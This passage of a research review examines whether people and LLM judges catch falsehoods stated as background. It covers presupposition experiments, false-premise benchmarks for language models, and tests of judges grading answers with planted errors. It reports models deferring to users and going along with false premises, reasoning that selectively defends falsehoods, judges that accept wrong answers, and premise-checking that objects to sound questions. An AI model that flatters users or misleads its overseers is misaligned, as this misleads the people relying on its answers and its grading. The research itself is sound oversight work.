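Every subordinate clause in these experiments added a detail about the subject of the sentence and interrupted the main clause. The 11-point difference is therefore an estimate for mid-sentence asides. It could be larger or smaller for an aside at the end of a sentence or for a presupposition in the strict sense.

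### Presupposed details in pictures and memories

Earlier experiments used stricter presuppositions but tested perception and memory instead of general knowledge. Hornby (1974), in *Surface structure and presupposition*, had people listen to a sentence and then decide whether it matched a picture shown for a fraction of a second. One sentence was "It is the girl that is riding the bicycle." People made more errors when the picture showed a girl on a scooter, contradicting the presupposition that someone is riding the bicycle, than when it showed a boy on a bicycle.

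They heard the sentence first and had little time to look, so they may have spent that time looking at the rider and never properly seen the scooter. Graders can look at an answer for as long as they like, as Baker and Wagner's students could.

*Presupposition: accepted information or embraced beliefs?* (Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither Hornby nor Brédart and Modolo really compared presupposition with assertion. Some linguists think "it was X who" sentences mainly separate the topic, which people are already thinking about, from what the speaker says about it. On that view, both experiments found that errors in the topic are harder to spot, which is a slightly different result.

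In their own experiment, Giunta and colleagues showed Italian speakers a short cartoon about a cat, then played them recorded sentences that misdescribed it. The false detail was an assertion, a presupposition in the background, or a presupposition that the speaker's intonation put in focus. The 86 participants whose data they analysed answered "true", "false" or "I don't know", and took a second test a week later. Putting a presupposed falsehood in focus had no apparent effect on how often people recognised it immediately. It affected what they remembered a week later, but only for definite descriptions (phrases such as "the bowl"), not for clauses about time.

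The immediate result does not fit well with the idea that focus makes people check a word more closely. Focus also does not reliably improve memory for wording. *Influence of Focus Alternative Sets on Memory* reports that Cowles and colleagues (2012), who used the same altered-text task as Sturt and colleagues, found that people did not always detect changes to focused words equally well.

Wording that presupposes something false can also give people false memories. Baker and Wagner describe an experiment by Loftus and Zanni (1975), who showed people a film of a car accident and asked some of them "Did you see the broken headlight?" and others "Did you see a broken headlight?" The film showed no broken headlight, but people who heard "the", which presupposes one, were more likely to say yes. They had only a fading memory to check the question against, so the result applies more to graders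 who are unsure of a fact than to those who know it.

Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory: Pragmatic Constraints*, tested whether people accept such details no matter who supplies them. They showed 106 students slides of a car accident and then gave them a questionnaire. Two of the three groups got a version that mentioned four things that were not in the slides, such as "the bushes on the southeast corner". One of these two groups also read that the questions came from a lawyer for the driver who had caused the accident. Two days later, all the students said which things they had seen.

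In a second experiment, 111 high-school students read an account of the same accident, with or without three false details. The account with the false details came from either a bystander or the driver at fault. The table gives the average number of false details students in each group reported seeing.

| Experiment | No false details supplied | No source, or a bystander | Lawyer or driver at fault |
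|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire (out of 4) | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Eyewitness account (out of 3) | 0.58 | 1.11 | 0.78 |

When the source was suspect, the number was no longer significantly higher than in the group that had read no false details. It was still slightly higher in both experiments, so a small effect may have remained. All three groups gave similar answers about things that really were in the slides, so the students had not simply become more likely to answer "no".

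Accommodation therefore depends partly on whether the listener trusts the speaker. A grader who has been warned that a chatbot invents details may be less ready to accept its background statements. But the study did not compare presupposed details with asserted ones, and distrusting a source isn't enough to identify which of its details are false. Dodd and Bradshaw also set aside presuppositions that the listener already knows to be false, because they thought nobody was likely to claim that people would accept those. A year later, Erickson and Mattson published their paper on the Moses illusion.

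### When background wording exposes a contradiction

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) got the opposite result to Baker and Wagner's. They told 94 students to search short texts for contradictions. Any contradiction was between the last two sentences. One text said that voters' preferences fluctuated frequently. Its last sentence either explained "this stability" in their opinions or ended with "thus stabilizing political opinions". The first wording treats the stability as already established, and the second presents it as new.

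In one-paragraph texts, students found 89% of the contradictions when the wording marked the information as given and 68% when it marked it as new. When two more paragraphs came first, they found 64% and 38%. Most students who missed a contradiction still rated their understanding as good, including 24 of the 29 who missed it in the hardest condition.

In Glenberg and colleagues' explanation, a reader who meets given information looks for the earlier passage it refers to. When she reads "this stability", she looks back for a mention of stability and finds fluctuations instead. New information doesn't refer to an earlier passage, so she adds it to what she has read without comparing the two.

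The same account can explain why the result is reversed for facts about the world. Nothing in "Hieroglyphics, which is usually associated with the Russians" refers back to an earlier sentence. To notice the error, the reader has to recall what she knows about hieroglyphics, and the subordinate clause gives her no particular reason to do so. Baker and Wagner reply in much the same way, arguing that their task required readers to compare the text with prior knowledge, while Glenberg and colleagues' task required them to compare parts of the text with each other.

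Background wording could help a grader notice an error that contradicts an earlier part of the answer, but hide an error that she can catch only from her own knowledge. If an answer says that the earthquake struck at dawn and later refers to "this late-afternoon earthquake", the word "this" points her back to the earlier statement, where she can notice the conflict. If the answer mentions the time only once, she has to recall the correct time herself.

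### Whether readers check everything anyway

If people automatically compared everything they read with what they know, it would be surprising if they noticed a false fact more often in a main clause than in a subordinate one. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, argue that readers do make this comparison routinely and with little effort. They were responding to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who held that understanding a statement involves accepting it at first, and that rejecting it takes a separate, effortful step.

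Richter and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from a spelling task. Thirty-two students saw three-word German sentences one word at a time and judged whether a particular word was spelled correctly, regardless of whether the sentence was true. When the last word was spelled correctly, they took 893 milliseconds to respond if it made the sentence obviously false and 744 if it made the sentence true. When it was misspelled, the difference was only about 46 milliseconds. In their account, the falsehood prompted a "no", which interfered with the "yes" that the correct spelling required.

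In another experiment, 38 students studied true and false statements, some while also responding to a tone. They later judged 82% of the statements correctly whether or not they had been distracted, and did no better if they had studied the statements in order to remember which were true. In a further experiment, the distraction did impair students' later judgements of false statements, but only when they knew little about the subject. Richter and colleagues therefore limit their claim to readers who have relevant knowledge that they are sure of and can easily recall.

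Baker and Wagner's facts should have met those conditions for most of their students, who still missed many of the errors. The two sets of results are compatible, though, because Richter and colleagues used short, plain assertions with obvious falsehoods, none of them in the background. They also measured interference with another task, which can occur even if the reader never notices the error.

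A later study, *Validating presupposed versus focused text information* (2017), did vary placement while measuring reading speed. People read stories that mentioned, for example, a truck. A character later referred to a vehicle that either matched the earlier one or didn't, and the wording presented it as either given or new. Readers slowed down at mismatches by similar amounts in both cases, across several grammatical constructions. This counts against the idea that readers don't check presupposed material at all, at least when it conflicts with something earlier in the same text.

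Readers may slow down at an error without being able to report it. In *Text validation*, Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023) first confirmed that readers slowed down at inconsistencies in a text, then asked other readers to judge whether the same sentences were consistent with what came before. These readers missed almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the sentences into direct questions, people answered the inconsistent ones about as accurately as the consistent ones, so lack of knowledge was probably not the problem. Singer and colleagues propose that a passive check detects inconsistencies that readers never become aware of.

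Placement might therefore matter mainly after this first check, by affecting whether a reader notices a mismatch that has already slowed her down. That would explain why placement affected detection in Baker and Wagner's study but not the amount of slowing in the 2017 study, although the two used different kinds of error. A proper test would record reading times and underlining for the same false facts in main and subordinate clauses.

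## Language models answering questions with false presuppositions

Language models now do much of the grading of AI answers, but most research on how they handle falsehoods stated as background tests them on answering questions rather than grading answers. A typical test puts a false premise in the user's question and records whether the model corrects it.

These tests matter to oversight because a grader has to catch any false premise that an answer accepts. An LLM judge reads the user's question before grading the answer, so a question that misled the answering model may also mislead the judge, especially if the two models are similar.

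Still, how models answer questions is only indirect evidence of how well they judge answers. A judge may be less inclined to agree with the user, and it must also assess an answer, which could draw its attention away from the question. Most of these studies also don't compare a presupposed falsehood with the same falsehood asserted, so they measure how often models miss errors in questions, but not how presupposing an error affects whether models miss it.

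### Early results

Yu and colleagues found in 2022 that about a quarter of the Reddit questions in the CREPE dataset contained a false presupposition. The systems they tested were moderately good at finding what a question presupposed but struggled to tell whether it was true.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on semantic illusions like the Moses question and on reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The GPT-3 models made more human-like errors as they grew larger, but the ChatGPT models mostly avoided them, so a result from one model may not hold for its successor.

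### Two medical tests, two very different scores

GPT-5 corrected over 90% of the false assumptions in one set of medical questions and at most 43% in another. The difference is probably due mainly to how the researchers chose the questions.

The harder set comes from *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 994 common myths about cancer and had a model write patients' questions that took the myths for granted. In one, someone asks what to expect now that their 70-year-old mother with advanced lymphoma will get no treatment, as her companions have told her. In fact, doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it. A model answered each question, and GPT-4o checked whether the answer had corrected the myth. The researchers kept questions that the model had failed, and cancer specialists approved 585 of the 888 they reviewed.

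Gemini-1.5-Pro did best in the original tests, fully correcting 27% of the false premises, while GPT-4o corrected 6%. A system in which several models play doctors and confer corrected 2%. GPT-4-Turbo corrected only 15% of the Cancer-Myth premises, even though specialists gave its answers to 25 real patients' questions an average of 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for answers by licensed social workers. Zhu and colleagues later tested newer models for the version they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. None, including GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet, corrected more than 43%.

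Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *What Patients Really Ask*, took their questions from Google's "People Also Ask" box, after searching for the 200 most prescribed drugs in the United States. Of the 4,012 questions they collected, 16% rested on a false assumption, such as "Why is metformin banned in the US?" (it isn't). They tested ten models on 359 questions that two different models had both put in this category:

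| Model | False assumptions addressed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% |
| MedGemma 27B | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% |
| Three Llama models | 44–51% |
| Meditron 70B, MedAlpaca 7B and OpenBioLLM 70B | 16–28% |

GPT-4o scored 86% on Xiong and colleagues' questions and 6% on Cancer-Myth. Xiong and colleagues did not select questions that models had failed, and many of the assumptions are easy to spot. They also gave credit to any answer that challenged, corrected or neutralised the assumption without adding new errors, whereas the Cancer-Myth figures count only full corrections. The Cancer-Myth figures are therefore better for comparing models on hard cases than for estimating how often a patient would get an uncorrected answer. In Xiong and colleagues' study, GPT-5 scored the answers, including its own, although the researchers checked its scoring against human judgements.

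### Changing how the question presents the falsehood

Sieker and colleagues varied the wording of false premises in FLEX, a set of 1,104 German questions. Each question presupposed that a leading politician had done something at a rival party's conference. For example, one asked whether the politician's own party resented the fact that he had held a language course there. The questions combined 23 presupposition triggers with three sentence types, plausible and implausible activities, and eight pairings of parties. The researchers put every question to each model three times.

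GPT-4o rejected 84% of the false premises, Llama-3-8B 16% and Mistral-7B 2%. (The paper's text gives 50% for Llama, but its tables give 16%.) All three models are old. The plausibility of a premise had the most consistent effect on whether it was rejected. GPT-4o rejected 94% of the premises about unlikely activities such as karaoke, but only 74% of those about ordinary ones such as giving a speech. People in the Moses experiments also missed more errors when the errors were close to the truth.

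The trigger mattered less consistently. GPT-4o's rejection rate ranged from 74% for possessives to 90% for change-of-state verbs such as "stop", but the type of trigger had little effect after controlling for the other factors. Putting the trigger under a negation or a word like "possibly" made no clear difference to GPT-4o, but Llama rejected 21% of the premises in plain questions and only 9% in those with "possibly" or similar words. FLEX presupposes the falsehood in every version, so it compares different kinds of presupposition but doesn't compare presupposition with assertion.

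Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tried to compare presupposed falsehoods with openly presented ones, using 25 facts and a small Italian model, Minerva-7B. When the question presupposed a falsehood, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt presented the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model was wrong on only one to four facts, depending on the wording.

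The question changed along with the placement of the falsehood, so placement may not explain all of this apparently large effect. The open versions asked about the false claim itself, while the presupposed version asked about something else, so the model could answer it without considering which country London is in. A fairer test would assert that London is the capital of France and then ask for its population. The London example is also the kind of aside that Potts distinguishes from presuppositions.

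In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions and requests at five increasing levels of user confidence in the claim. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile. The table shows how often three of the models, with reasoning switched on, disagreed with false claims at each level.

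| What the user writes | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the claim is true | 79% | 79% | 84% |
| Mentions having heard it and asks for more | 69% | 71% | 79% |
| Calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence | 63% | 67% | 76% |
| Says credible sources support it and asks for an article confirming it | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| Demands a report confirming it | 30% | 63% | 59% |

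The researchers also tested Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged over the five levels, the reasoning models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false claims. Turning reasoning on raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. The levels differ in how strongly the user states the claim and in what the user asks for, so grammatical placement does not explain the decline down the table.

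Reasoning sometimes helped a model defend a false claim. The researchers read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a falsehood. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning, but usually then assembled flawed evidence and reached a confident conclusion. In 43%, the model appeared to use facts selectively or misleadingly in its reasoning.

### A judge that receives the claim

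Sathyanathan and colleagues had too many answers to mark by hand, so they used GPT-OSS 20B as a judge. They gave it each claim with the model's answer and asked whether the answer agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or did neither. Three people labelled 400 of these pairs to check the judge, and at least two of them agreed on 397. The judge had an F1 score of 0.93 against these majority labels.

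F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R). For the label "disagree", precision is the share of the judge's "disagree" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of real disagreements that it finds. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), so a judge needs both to be high to score well. The judge's F1 was 0.95 for agreement, 0.93 for disagreement and 0.80 for neutral answers, and the overall figure combines the three.

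A score of 0.93 is good, but giving the judge the claim as a separate sentence removes most of what could make a presupposed falsehood hard to catch. The judge only had to compare the claim with the answer, so it didn't have to detect that the answer took the Sphinx's location for granted. It also didn't need the Sphinx's actual location, because its instructions were to ignore its own knowledge and the researchers already had a record of which claims were true.

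A judge with only the question and answer would have to identify the background claim, recall the truth and compare the two. When GPT-OSS 20B answered the questions itself, it failed to challenge about 42% of the false claims, even with reasoning on. Its F1 score shows that a model can reliably label answers once someone has identified the claim, but it doesn't measure how many presupposed falsehoods the model would find unaided.

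### Ignorance, deference and unused knowledge

A model may leave a false premise uncorrected because, like a human grader, it lacks the relevant fact or fails to apply it. It may also know the fact but defer to the user, by agreeing with what they seem to believe or by keeping to the task they set. Counting uncorrected premises doesn't show which of these causes is responsible.

Asking neutrally about the same fact measures the model's ignorance. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject 16% of the false claims in Sathyanathan and colleagues' neutral questions and 41% when the user demanded a report. Missing knowledge can't explain the extra 25 points. The model's accuracy on true claims also rose, from 80% to 91%. It had become more likely to agree whether the user was right or wrong, which suggests deference.

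Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, tested models on questions with true and false premises about the same facts. Accuracy fell from 75% with true premises to 15% with false ones for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 62% to 16% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ignorance of the topic is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, but the comparison doesn't show whether the models deferred to the user or failed to apply what they knew.

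The clearest evidence of deference to a task comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. They wrote 300 requests with a false premise, such as one about the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008" (it launched in 2012). Given only the request, GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the premises, Claude Sonnet 4.5 99% and Gemini 3 Flash 80%. The researchers then added everyday instructions to the same requests, for example that the user was writing a thesis and wanted about 50 words in a particular format, with no extra explanation.

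They tried up to ten such versions of each request and counted a failure if the model went along with the premise in any of them. By that strict count, GPT-5.1 failed on 90% of the premises it had previously corrected, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 31%. A separate test, which tried each kind of instruction alone and then all of them together, gives a better idea of the risk in a single request:

| Model | Treated the premise as fact, request alone | With all the instructions |
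|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 4% |

The falsehood was in the same grammatical position in both versions, and the models nearly always objected to it when the request contained nothing else. So presupposing the falsehood wasn't enough to keep them from objecting. In some of the later failures, the models may have just been following instructions, since users had asked for no extra comments. An LLM judge also works under instructions about format and length, such as to return only a score. Those instructions could keep it from mentioning a false premise, though Chen and colleagues tested answering, not grading. Their own judge had a description of the error, so its 93.5% agreement with human labels, like the F1 score above, doesn't measure unaided detection.

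Chen and colleagues also argue that the model registers the error internally even when it doesn't correct it. Qwen3.5-9B assigned the false wording about the same probability in both versions of a request, with a correlation of 0.96. This is weak evidence, because the probabilities would be similar even if the model had never learned the fact. The model's correction of the premise in the shorter request is better evidence that it had learned the fact.

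Davide and Collovà looked for the true name in Minerva-7B's intermediate processing. In 25 of the model's 29 errors, it ranked among the top ten words at some point. When they removed the part of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the false name, the model gave a corrected answer in 11 of those 25 cases. Removing a random part of the same size corrected none. The true name was apparently available in many of these cases, but the result fits both deference and a failure to apply the fact.

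Another approach is to reword the question until the model gets it right. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call a confident wrong answer a semantic illusion if some rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer without adding information. If none does, they call it a confabulation and conclude that the model probably lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B ordinary factual questions. With ten rewordings per question, 62% of the models' errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and in the other 2% the model expressed uncertainty. When one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

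Semantic illusions were easier to fix than confabulations. Seven methods that use uncertainty to detect errors corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. However, an error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers the question correctly even once in many attempts. For the typical question in that group, models answered only 13% to 17% of 30 rewordings correctly, depending on the model, so some of these successes may have been lucky guesses.

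Kim and colleagues also use "semantic illusion" more broadly than psychologists do, since their questions contain no planted wrong word. Their test distinguishes knowledge a model lacks from knowledge it can sometimes retrieve, but it wasn't designed to detect deference. An experimenter could test for deference by keeping the false premise but removing the user who believes it, for example by asking the model to check a stranger's question for mistakes. This task would also be much closer to what an LLM judge does.

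### Detecting and correcting false premises

Wang and colleagues built DEDUCE, a method that makes a model examine a question before answering it. The model breaks the question into short factual claims, then checks whether each is true and whether any contradict each other. One copy of the model proposes a way to respond, a second criticises it, and a third settles any disagreement. The model then points out the errors and answers the corrected question. The researchers also trained models to do this in fewer separate steps.

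Accuracy rose substantially on MisFactQA, a set of questions with factual errors that they assembled. The figures are for the trained version:

| Model | Before | With DEDUCE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 71% |
| Gemma3-12B | 24% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 85% |

Putting a few worked examples in the prompt achieved much of the gain for Llama, raising its accuracy to 64%. The untrained version of DEDUCE raised it to 70%. When the researchers removed DEDUCE's summary of errors, accuracy fell to 66%, and when they removed its plan for responding, accuracy fell to 45%. Planning how to respond to an error seems to have mattered more than diagnosing it separately, although the planning step may have found some errors by itself.

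DEDUCE's correction rate counts only questions that contain errors, so it doesn't measure how often the method flags errors in questions that have none. Other studies suggest that such false alarms can be a serious problem. Zhu and colleagues used an automatic method to refine a prompt that warned models about false premises, which raised the correction rate on Cancer-Myth to 80%. But the models also reported false premises in 41% of 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contained none, and their scores on other medical tests fell by a tenth.

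*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a similar problem with questions from CREPE. The researchers told models to point out any false assumption instead of answering. A Llama model objected to 74% of the false premises but also to 57% of the sound questions, in one case by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Many objections to false premises were also wrong. Llama objected correctly to only 47% of the false premises, as judged by an automatic comparison with CREPE's own corrections.

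The researchers conclude that the instruction made the models more willing to object but didn't help them tell which premises were false. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) traces the poor performance of premise-checking methods on ordinary questions to weak fact-checking, which too often rejects presuppositions because it lacks evidence for them.

Choosing when to challenge a question worked better than always challenging it. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* trained a small classifier on the Llama model's internal activity and used it to pick the 35% of questions most likely to need checking. The model then objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. When the same number of questions were picked at random, it objected to 26% of the false premises and 20% of the sound questions.

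## LLM judges grading answers with planted errors

To find out what an LLM judge misses, experimenters need answers with known errors. They usually take a good answer, change one thing in it and have the judge grade both versions. Suppose they change "dawn" to "late afternoon" in an answer about the San Francisco fires. If the score stays the same, the judge either missed the error or didn't penalize it.

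Some experimenters have the judge score each version separately, and others have it choose between the two. When choosing, a judge that misses every error will still be right half the time, so 60% accuracy is poor, and accuracy well below 50% means the judge tends to pick the flawed answer.

A judge that gives an answer a lower score may have objected to something other than the planted error. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), the planted error is a citation of a document that a newer one has replaced. The researchers count it as caught only if the judge names the outdated document and says that it has been replaced, so reporting a content error doesn't count. They also count the judges' complaints about correct answers, because a judge that objected to everything would otherwise seem good at finding errors.

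Almost none of these tests control whether a sentence asserts a falsehood or takes it for granted. Unless noted, their results are about errors in general.

### Noticing an error without marking it down

A judge asked for an overall mark may point out a wrong date and still give full marks because the explanation is sound. A coarse scale makes this more likely. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had four large models score 16 answers to each of 300 questions. On average, fewer than half of the answers were correct, but on a scale of 1 to 6, between 10 and 15 of the 16 typically tied for the top score. On a scale of 1 to 100, only two to four did, and the models became much better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The models gave no comments, so we can't tell which errors they had noticed, but the shorter scale left little room to penalise a small error.

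A model can also avoid an error without mentioning it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models played the judge in court cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. They adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. Yet under an ordinary prompt they named and corrected it just 9% of the time, and a reminder of their duty raised that to 25%. The low adoption rate doesn't show that they checked the lawyer's argument against the record, because they may have remembered the case. The models therefore seem to miss nearly every error if judged only by their comments, but hardly any if judged only by the outcomes.

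### What the early tests found

LLM judges looked unreliable in the first large tests. Doddapaneni and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, produced 2,400 altered answers with 22 kinds of flaw, including factual errors and faulty reasoning. Five models then popular as judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average. Son and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, introduced KUDGE, a set of Korean answers with human ratings, and found that judges often failed to penalise corrupted answers, including those with factual mistakes.

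The models in these studies are now well out of date, so their miss rates say little about current judges.

### Subtle errors, polish and padding

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, built 2,092 pairs of answers to questions on medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. One answer in each pair was correct. GPT-4o wrote the other to contain one of four kinds of error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, an overclaim (a cautious statement made absolute) or an omission (a missing qualification, such as a drug's contraindication). The invented facts most resemble the false hour in the earthquake answer, because each had to be plausible and fit the text around it.

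To keep the errors subtle, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each one from 1 to 5 in a separate step, with 5 meaning that only an expert would spot it. GPT-4o rewrote anything rated below 4, up to three times. About a fifth of the answers never reached 4 but stayed in the set after one researcher confirmed that they contained the intended error.

Each pair came in three versions. The plain version was the original, and the polished version had a more formal and authoritative tone. In the padded version, the flawed answer was about twice its original length and kept its error, while the correct answer stayed the same. Seven judges saw every pair in both orders and chose the better answer overall. The last column of the table comes from a separate, harder set.

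| Judge | Right on invented facts | Same verdict after polishing | Same verdict after padding | Right on invented facts, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 95% | 94% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 95% | 88% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 95% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 98% | 87% | 67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 97% | 66% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 96% | 67% | 42% |
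| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 91% | 59% | 27% |

Polish had little effect on the judges' accuracy, but padding made the weaker judges much less accurate. Across all four types of error, GPT-4o was right on about nine in ten plain pairs, but it was right on both the plain and padded versions for only 62% of pairs. The extra text may have distracted it from the error, as extra detail did for people answering the survivors question. Or GPT-4o may have favored the longer answer, especially as the prompt asked which was more complete, and the test can't separate these explanations.

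Newer models also favour elaborate answers. Subramanian tested models on RM-Bench, a set of paired answers in which the two often differ by a small error. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the better answer 86% of the time when it was the more elaborate one and 71% of the time when it was the less elaborate one. For GPT-5.6 without reasoning, the figures were 92% and 84%.

For the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to each correct answer and one or two true statements to the incorrect one. In the 39 pairs with an invented fact, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer containing it more than half the time. The percentages are rough because there were so few of these pairs. The harder set is still closer to real grading than the plain pairs are, because a grader rarely has a flawless version of the same answer for comparison.

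It is less clear what made an error subtle. GPT-4o's subtlety ratings only weakly predicted which errors the judges missed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answers to 200 of the same questions, GPT-4o rated the errors about as subtle as those in its own answers. But the judges' accuracy on invented facts fell by 22 to 40 points, including a 22-point drop when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was itself the judge. Claude may have chosen falsehoods closer to the truth, or put them in less prominent parts of the sentence. Li and colleagues didn't record where in a sentence each error fell, so we can't tell whether placement mattered.

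The researchers also checked whether judges had reached correct verdicts by finding the planted error rather than by guessing. In a sample of 700 correct verdicts, another model classified 89% of the judges' explanations as identifying the error. That is probably a slight underestimate, because the checking model was sometimes stricter than a human reviewer.

Judges that were good at finding invented facts were not necessarily good at finding omissions. Of the seven judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on invented facts but the worst on omissions, at 86%. GPT-4o-mini was the worst on invented facts but scored 95% on omissions. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it finds a particular kind of error, possibly including background errors.

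### Errors in the reasoning and errors in the answer

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) came closest to testing the effect of an error's placement, by varying whether it was in the working or in the final answer. They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and planted each error automatically by replacing a number with a similar wrong one. Three LLM judges then decided whether to accept each solution. Each judge could reason before answering and gave three verdicts per solution, of which the majority counted.

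| What the researchers changed | DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted | Qwen3.6 accepted | R1-distill accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number midway through the working | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| The final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The final answer, and the same number throughout the working | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the working had no measurable effect on how often the judges accepted a solution. Deleting the last quarter of the working lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. But when the final answer was wrong, the two larger judges rejected most solutions.

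The two larger judges became more lenient when the wrong number ran through the working as well as the answer. If they had checked every step, they should have been at least as strict. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these judges were mainly checking whether the working agreed with the answer. R1-distill, a much smaller model, did not show this pattern and accepted most of the wrong answers anyway.

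A judge may likewise be less likely to catch a falsehood that an answer states consistently. If an answer gives the wrong time for the earthquake throughout, a judge can't catch the error by looking back for a contradiction, as Glenberg and colleagues' readers did.

However, each step of a solution asserts its result, even a wrong one, so comparing errors in the working with errors in the final answer doesn't compare presupposition with assertion. The researchers also didn't check whether later steps used the altered number, so some changes may have looked like harmless slips in a solution that still ended correctly. The false hour is similar in that the explanation the user asked for is right without it. If judges concentrate on whether an answer gives the user the right result, they could miss a wrong detail elsewhere, whatever its grammatical form.

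Taşaltı and colleagues describe two similar studies from 2026, both in English. Sun and colleagues gave judges solutions with correct answers but invalid reasoning, and leading models rated up to half of them flawless. Mittal and Arike found that judges were much better at detecting an error in a chain of reasoning than at locating it.

This weakness affects published scores. The judges had the same task as judges in CoT-Pass@k, a measure meant to credit a model only when sound reasoning led to its correct answer. Requiring a judge's approval lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for older models and 4.1 for newer ones. Because the judges let corrupted reasoning through, the smaller drop is weak evidence that the newer models reason soundly.

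### Why inserted fallacies were easy to catch

Some judges have done far better on a different planted-error test. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye et al., 2024) introduced CALM, a set of bias tests for LLM judges. Its fallacy-oversight test inserts flawed reasoning into the better of two answers, so a reliable judge should switch to the other one.

Subramanian ran this test on decision models, which are cheap judges that give a probability for each option without writing text. Five of them, including Kev-4B, which has about four billion parameters, switched 95% to 98% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 switched 97% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 93%, and GPT-5.6 89% or 90%, depending on whether it reasoned first.

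These judges could compare the answer containing the planted error with an unspoiled one. Kev-4B's detection rate fell from 97% to 74% when it scored the answers one at a time, and to 69% when it worked through a checklist for each answer. The high figures therefore apply to choosing between two answers, and an overseer scoring a single answer would probably catch fewer fallacies.

A switch also doesn't prove that the judge recognised the fallacy. The same judges often switched away from the better answer when it had only been rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone. Kev-4B changed between 60% and 93% of its verdicts after these rewrites, and the larger models changed between 58% and 91%. Two of the judges tested, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, had both confirmed, though, that at least 83% of each kind of rewrite kept the substance of the answer. Some of the judges' success with fallacies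 may have come from penalising clumsy or unusual writing.

A plausible wrong answer can be harder to catch than a bad argument, because the judge may have to solve the problem itself rather than just read the answer. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and one answer in each pair is wrong. Kev-4B chose correctly in 67% of these pairs, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B, which is the same size as Kev-4B, improved from 66% to 84% when it could reason before choosing.

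The late-afternoon earthquake is a mixture of the two. Nothing in the sentence sounds wrong, so careful reading isn't enough to catch the error. But a judge that knows when the earthquake happened only has to recall the time and compare it with the text, without solving anything. People fail at this step on the Moses question, and neither the fallacy test nor JudgeBench isolates it.

When LLM judges make mistakes, they tend to accept wrong answers rather than reject correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small judges, accepted wrong answers made up 60% to 65% of the mistakes by the best three. A developer who trains on such verdicts will more often reward an error than punish a correct answer, at least on a similar mix of questions.

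### Falsehoods that come with the task

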